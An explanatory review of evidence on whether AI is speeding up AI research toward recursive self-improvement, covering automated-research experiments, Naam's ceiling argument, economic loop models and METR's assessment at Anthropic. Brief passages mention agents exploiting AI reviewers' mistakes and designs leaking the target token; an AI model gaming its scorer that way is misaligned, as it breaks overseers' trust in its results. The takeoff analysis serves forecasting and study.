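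Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison, and the original authors had spent months on them. But the reviewers mainly objected to badly chosen data and faulty reasoning, which more time might not have fixed.

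The choice of models may matter more. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. They also didn't test GPT-6 Astra.

### How much people still direct

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

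Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. The success rate on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of what the agents can do alone. OpenAI's claim is consistent with the results of Kirgis and colleagues, because an intern who works on well-defined tasks doesn't have to decide when to abandon a question.

Anthropic reports that its agents ran a research project from start to finish. The goal was to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct labels, the score is the share of this 20-point gap that the strong model recovers when trained on the weak labels. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, which would give the strong model 64.6% accuracy in this example.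 The agents recovered 97%, which would give it 79.4%, in 800 hours of combined work and with about $18,000 of computing.

The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The large gap between people and agents on the small task is therefore weak evidence about progress in training real systems.

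Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

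These moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked cases where the person had chosen badly. On 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the person's choice only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more meaningful than either percentage, though it depends on Claude's judgments.

### Speed-ups, combinations and new principles

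The table sorts the main results by what kind of improvement they are and how far anyone has tested them.

| Result | Kind of improvement | Largest test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's code for training Gemini | Faster version of the same calculation | Training of Gemini | Google's own report |
| AlphaEvolve's chip circuit | Simpler version of the same circuit | Accepted for a future TPU | Google's own report, after verification |
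| Autoresearch | Tuning and fixes | Small language model | Karpathy's own report |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Faster version of the same training | Small model | Anthropic's own report |
| Four speedrun records | Bug fixes, tuning and borrowed ideas | 124 million weights | Public code and contest records |
| ASI-Arch | Combinations of known parts | 1.3 billion weights | Xu and colleagues' own tests, with public code |
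| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | New algorithm | Not a training method | Anyone can check the formulas |

Google's changes are the only ones in the table that a developer has used to train a leading model or build a chip, and only Google can confirm their effect. The matrix algorithm is the most original result, but it is mathematics, not a new way to build AI systems. None of the agents found anything comparable to attention or gradient descent.

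People sometimes find new methods in small experiments. For example, a person introduced Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights, in the NanoGPT speedrun, and developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2. METR counts Muon as a breakthrough.

Agents might greatly speed up AI research without finding new principles. Anthropic argues that major ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun is consistent with this. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it another 3 times faster, and invented ideas another 1.6 times faster.

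But the speedrun may understate the value of inventions. METR cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer. In a contest that uses a small model, such an innovation may look no better than a minor adjustment.

### How cheap and reliable the score has to be

Every successful search here scored its candidates automatically. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the need for automatic scoring limits AlphaEvolve, which can't work on problems that require experiments done by hand.

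AI agents can search for better designs even when each test takes substantial compute. An autoresearch trial takes about five minutes, while the 1,773 small designs in ASI-Arch took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or between five and six GPU-hours each. AlphaEvolve could test a thousand candidates at 100 hours of computing each, a total of 100,000 hours, which a large company can afford. A model that makes better proposals needs fewer tests, so each test can use more compute.

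Reliability is harder to achieve. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that self-improving systems use, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. The systems in their survey with the strongest signals also made the most convincing improvements. The signal AlphaEvolve used for its circuit is near the top of this ranking.

Developers also have to screen out false successes, and in doing so they can discard real ones. ASI-Arch automatically discards any design whose training error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the design gives the model access to the next token, which it is supposed to predict. The rule is sensible because such leaks are common and gains of that size are rare, but it would also discard a genuine breakthrough.

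AI agents might be able to search for answers to research questions if AI reviewers could score their papers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could then train agents to write papers that the reviewers accept, much as they already train models on problems with checkable answers. They can't tell whether their AI reviewers were good enough, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Testing the reviewers would require good papers as well as bad ones. Training against AI reviewers would also reward agents for exploiting the reviewers' mistakes.

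Even a perfect reviewer wouldn't decide which question to study. Chen and colleagues distinguish checking an answer from deciding what is worth evaluating, and their ranking covers only checking. For example, a reliable test of attention designs can show which of two designs is better, but not whether the next month's computing would be better used on training data.

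## Does each improvement get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding it?

Progress can slow down even if every search for an improvement succeeds. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the last. If each improvement also doubles the speed at which AI systems do that work, improvements keep arriving at a steady rate. If each one speeds them up by only 10%, the next takes about 80% longer to arrive than the one before, and progress soon nearly stops.

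### Naam's ceiling

In his 2014 post *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (later updated), Naam argues that self-improving AI would slow down because improvements would get harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them. He points out that many problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Even the fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry need four times as much computation for a system twice as large. If designing minds is similar, an AI that is twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to build.

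Suppose a team of people with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. In the same amount of time, the AI does twice as much work as the team did. Because the work needed grows with the square of intelligence, this makes its successor only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent. In general,

next = 2 × √current.

The successor's intelligence is therefore 2.83, about 40% higher. The next successor reaches 3.36, an increase of 19%, followed by 3.67 and 3.83. The sequence never passes 4, because 2 × √4 is 4. Naam concludes that the AI could at most double its intelligence, which would not be a takeoff.

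The original post, as quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gave a different figure for the first step: the AI could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Both figures fit the same square law if the AI has different amounts of time. If it works for as long as the team did, the new AI's intelligence is 2.83. With a quarter of that time, it does a quarter of the work, and the new AI is half as intelligent, at 1.41, or about 70% of its designer's intelligence.

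### When earlier work carries over

The ceiling of 4 depends on the deadline. In one period, an AI of intelligence 4 can only build another AI of intelligence 4, but in two periods it would do twice the work and build one of intelligence 5.66.

The model also assumes that each generation starts from scratch. Engineers have instead improved the transformer one part at a time, keeping what worked. Naam's post doesn't calculate what happens if work accumulates, but we can rerun his numbers with that one change. In the table, every generation has the same amount of time, and the last three columns differ in how fast the total work needed grows with intelligence.

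| Generation | Naam's model | Work accumulates, cost grows as x | Work accumulates, cost grows as x² | Work accumulates, cost grows as x³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6 | 3.46 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 18 | 5.08 | 3.61 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 54 | 6.80 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 162 | 8.57 | 4.79 |
| 5 | 3.91 | 486 | 10.38 | 5.29 |

With Naam's own square law, intelligence now passes 4 in the second generation and keeps rising by nearly 2 per generation.

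Suppose reaching intelligence x takes x<sup>a</sup> units of work in total, and a system of intelligence x does x units of work per unit of time. Then x grows at the rate x<sup>2−a</sup>/a. If a = 1, growth is exponential. If a = 2, growth is linear. If a = 3, going from 10 to 20 takes four times as long as going from 5 to 10. Growth gets slower as a increases, but it has no ceiling for any value of a. Even if the work required grows exponentially with x, intelligence still rises roughly as the logarithm of time. If a is below 1, x reaches infinity in a finite time, which no physical process could do.

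Naam is right that a takeoff can keep accelerating only if difficulty grows no faster than about linearly, but the square law doesn't imply that improvement stops.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a more pessimistic position, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy finds run out quickly, so an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gains only log(w). If w is a million, the gain is 6 in base 10. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the total to 1,000,006, which increases the gain by almost nothing. Yudkowsky presents this as one of three possibilities, alongside steady exponential growth and an explosion. He compares them to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on whether each neutron leads to more or less than one new neutron on average.

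### More computers and more copies

*Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that Naam's model assumes a fixed amount of computing. Under the same square law, each doubling of intelligence takes more computing than the last, so the AI's progress depends on how much computing it can get. Naam's limit would apply to a system confined to one machine, but companies keep buying more machines.

The essay adds that improvement can matter without continuing forever. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, yet people have transformed the planet and cats haven't. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, but the example shows that improvements with diminishing returns can still add up to very large effects.

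The science fiction writer William Hertling agrees with Naam that an AI won't improve itself to superhuman levels within days or weeks. He expects a slower takeoff through copying. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. A single AI as capable as a person could then be copied into a whole population. This argument depends on hardware continuing to improve, which the AI's own intelligence doesn't guarantee.

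Naam's best evidence comes from companies. Intel has used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. Yet the time processors take to double in power has stayed roughly constant. Economists have found the same pattern in many industries, from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress takes ever more research. We need to know how fast AI methods improve, and how fast the resources behind them grow, to find out whether AI research is different.

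### What more research buys

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year. Gundlach and colleagues found a yearly factor of 1.5 for pretraining small models and 2.5 for the largest ones. For all stages of training combined, Whitfill and colleagues estimated a yearly factor of 3.5, and Ho (2026) estimated 10.

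If training gets 1.5 times more efficient each year, it will be about 8 times more efficient after five years. If it gets 10 times more efficient each year, it will be 100,000 times more efficient. The estimates differ partly because they cover different things, but Cunningham and colleagues also warn that nobody outside the companies knows how much compute recent models took to train.

Inputs have grown quickly too. The number of staff at leading developers rose two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, doubling the inputs eventually doubles efficiency, which economists call a return to research of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* defines the return more generally as r, where doubling the inputs multiplies the output by 2<sup>r</sup>.

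In the calculation with accumulated work, r is 1/a, so Naam's square law gives a return of 1/2. His model treats a system's intelligence and its research speed as the same thing. For real AI systems, we also need to know how much a more efficient training method improves the model and how much a better model speeds up research.

### The strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The loop has four steps:

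1. An AI model gains one point on the index.
2. The better model makes research more productive by some percentage.
3. With a return to research of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by about the same percentage.
4. In past data, the index has risen by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 2.7-fold. A 15% rise in efficiency is therefore worth about one point.

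So if each point makes research at least 15% more productive, it leads to at least one more point, and the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers that the figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents. At 9%, a one-point gain leads to about 0.6 more points, then about 0.35, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 including the first. At that rate, the loop amplifies progress from other sources but can't sustain progress without them.

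The result depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress we use. The table repeats the calculation for each estimate, assuming as before that research inputs triple every year.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 | 0.37 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 | 0.83 | 18% |
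| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole process | 3.5 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho (2026), whole process | 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, the loop would already be strong enough at 9%. But inputs have probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

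The 9% is also uncertain. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported about 4 times. People may misjudge their own productivity, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast doesn't necessarily make research four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. In a METR note (July 2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

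Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 post, estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that 1.7 times would be enough. Naam also thinks AI systems' results on OpenAI's real research tasks have been flat. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with other technologies. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

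### Waiting for experiments

A system that thinks much faster than people may still have to wait for its experiments. If experiments take half of a research project's time, a system that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed.

Hertling imagines an AI that has 1,000 ideas to test, each requiring 10 hours of training and two hours of checks. Running the tests one after another would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. He assumes that the AI needs 10,000 computers for itself, so it can't run many tests at once. Today's developers can run many at once, and they devote most of their research compute to doing so. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models.

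The supply of research ideas could grow much faster than the supply of compute. A 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft estimates that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper also lists hardware limits, diminishing returns and the difficulty of full automation as reasons an intelligence explosion might not happen.

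How much those extra researchers would achieve depends on whether labour can replace compute. If a thousand times as many researchers could design experiments that use less compute, find bugs before a run starts and predict more results in advance, they might need little extra compute. But if every idea had to pass the same large test, most of the researchers would sit idle. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces compute from how AI companies responded to changes in their relative prices. Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and others, call the findings inconclusive.

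Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the 3.3-fold annual growth in chips. If both trends continued and experiments had to keep pace with training runs, the number a developer could run would fall by between a sixth and a third every year. If small experiments were enough, the number would more than triple each year. The evidence from changes to the transformer falls in between, since experiments on small models were good for rejecting bad ideas but poor for ranking good ones.

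AI may also speed up only some kinds of research, in which case progress may jump and then stall. The code that AlphaEvolve sped up, for example, took only about 5% of Gemini's training time, so further work on it could save little. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most with work whose results take little compute to check, such as making existing code faster, and less with new architectures.

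### Measurements inside Anthropic

Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising only the general direction, rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, and the share measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the company's models improve.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

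The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but stresses that this number is very uncertain.

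This is strong evidence that, so far, Anthropic has become better at finding improvements at least as fast as they have become harder to find. It doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop as strong as they estimate would eventually make capabilities grow about 2.4 times as fast as they would from the same outside inputs alone. A doubling of the growth rate is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if those inputs stopped growing.

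There are several reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect:

- Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.
- The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other kinds of work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster.
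- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

Estimates of the speed-up have risen as newer models enter the data. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own documents gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, before METR added unreleased models and got 1.9. He says that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

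In informal polls, some Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If both 12 and 1.9 were accurate, most of the time saved on individual tasks would be lost elsewhere, for example in waiting for experiments.

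METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the project. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions. He said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

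Many forecasters brought their predictions forward after the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz points out that small differences in the rate of acceleration can lead to very different dates. For example, the next three years will contain about ten years of progress at today's pace if the pace doubles every year, but only about five if it rises by 40% a year.

Better data could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both, to learn whether one can replace the other. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures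 only how well a model predicts text, which was a poor guide to some changes to attention. That month, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.
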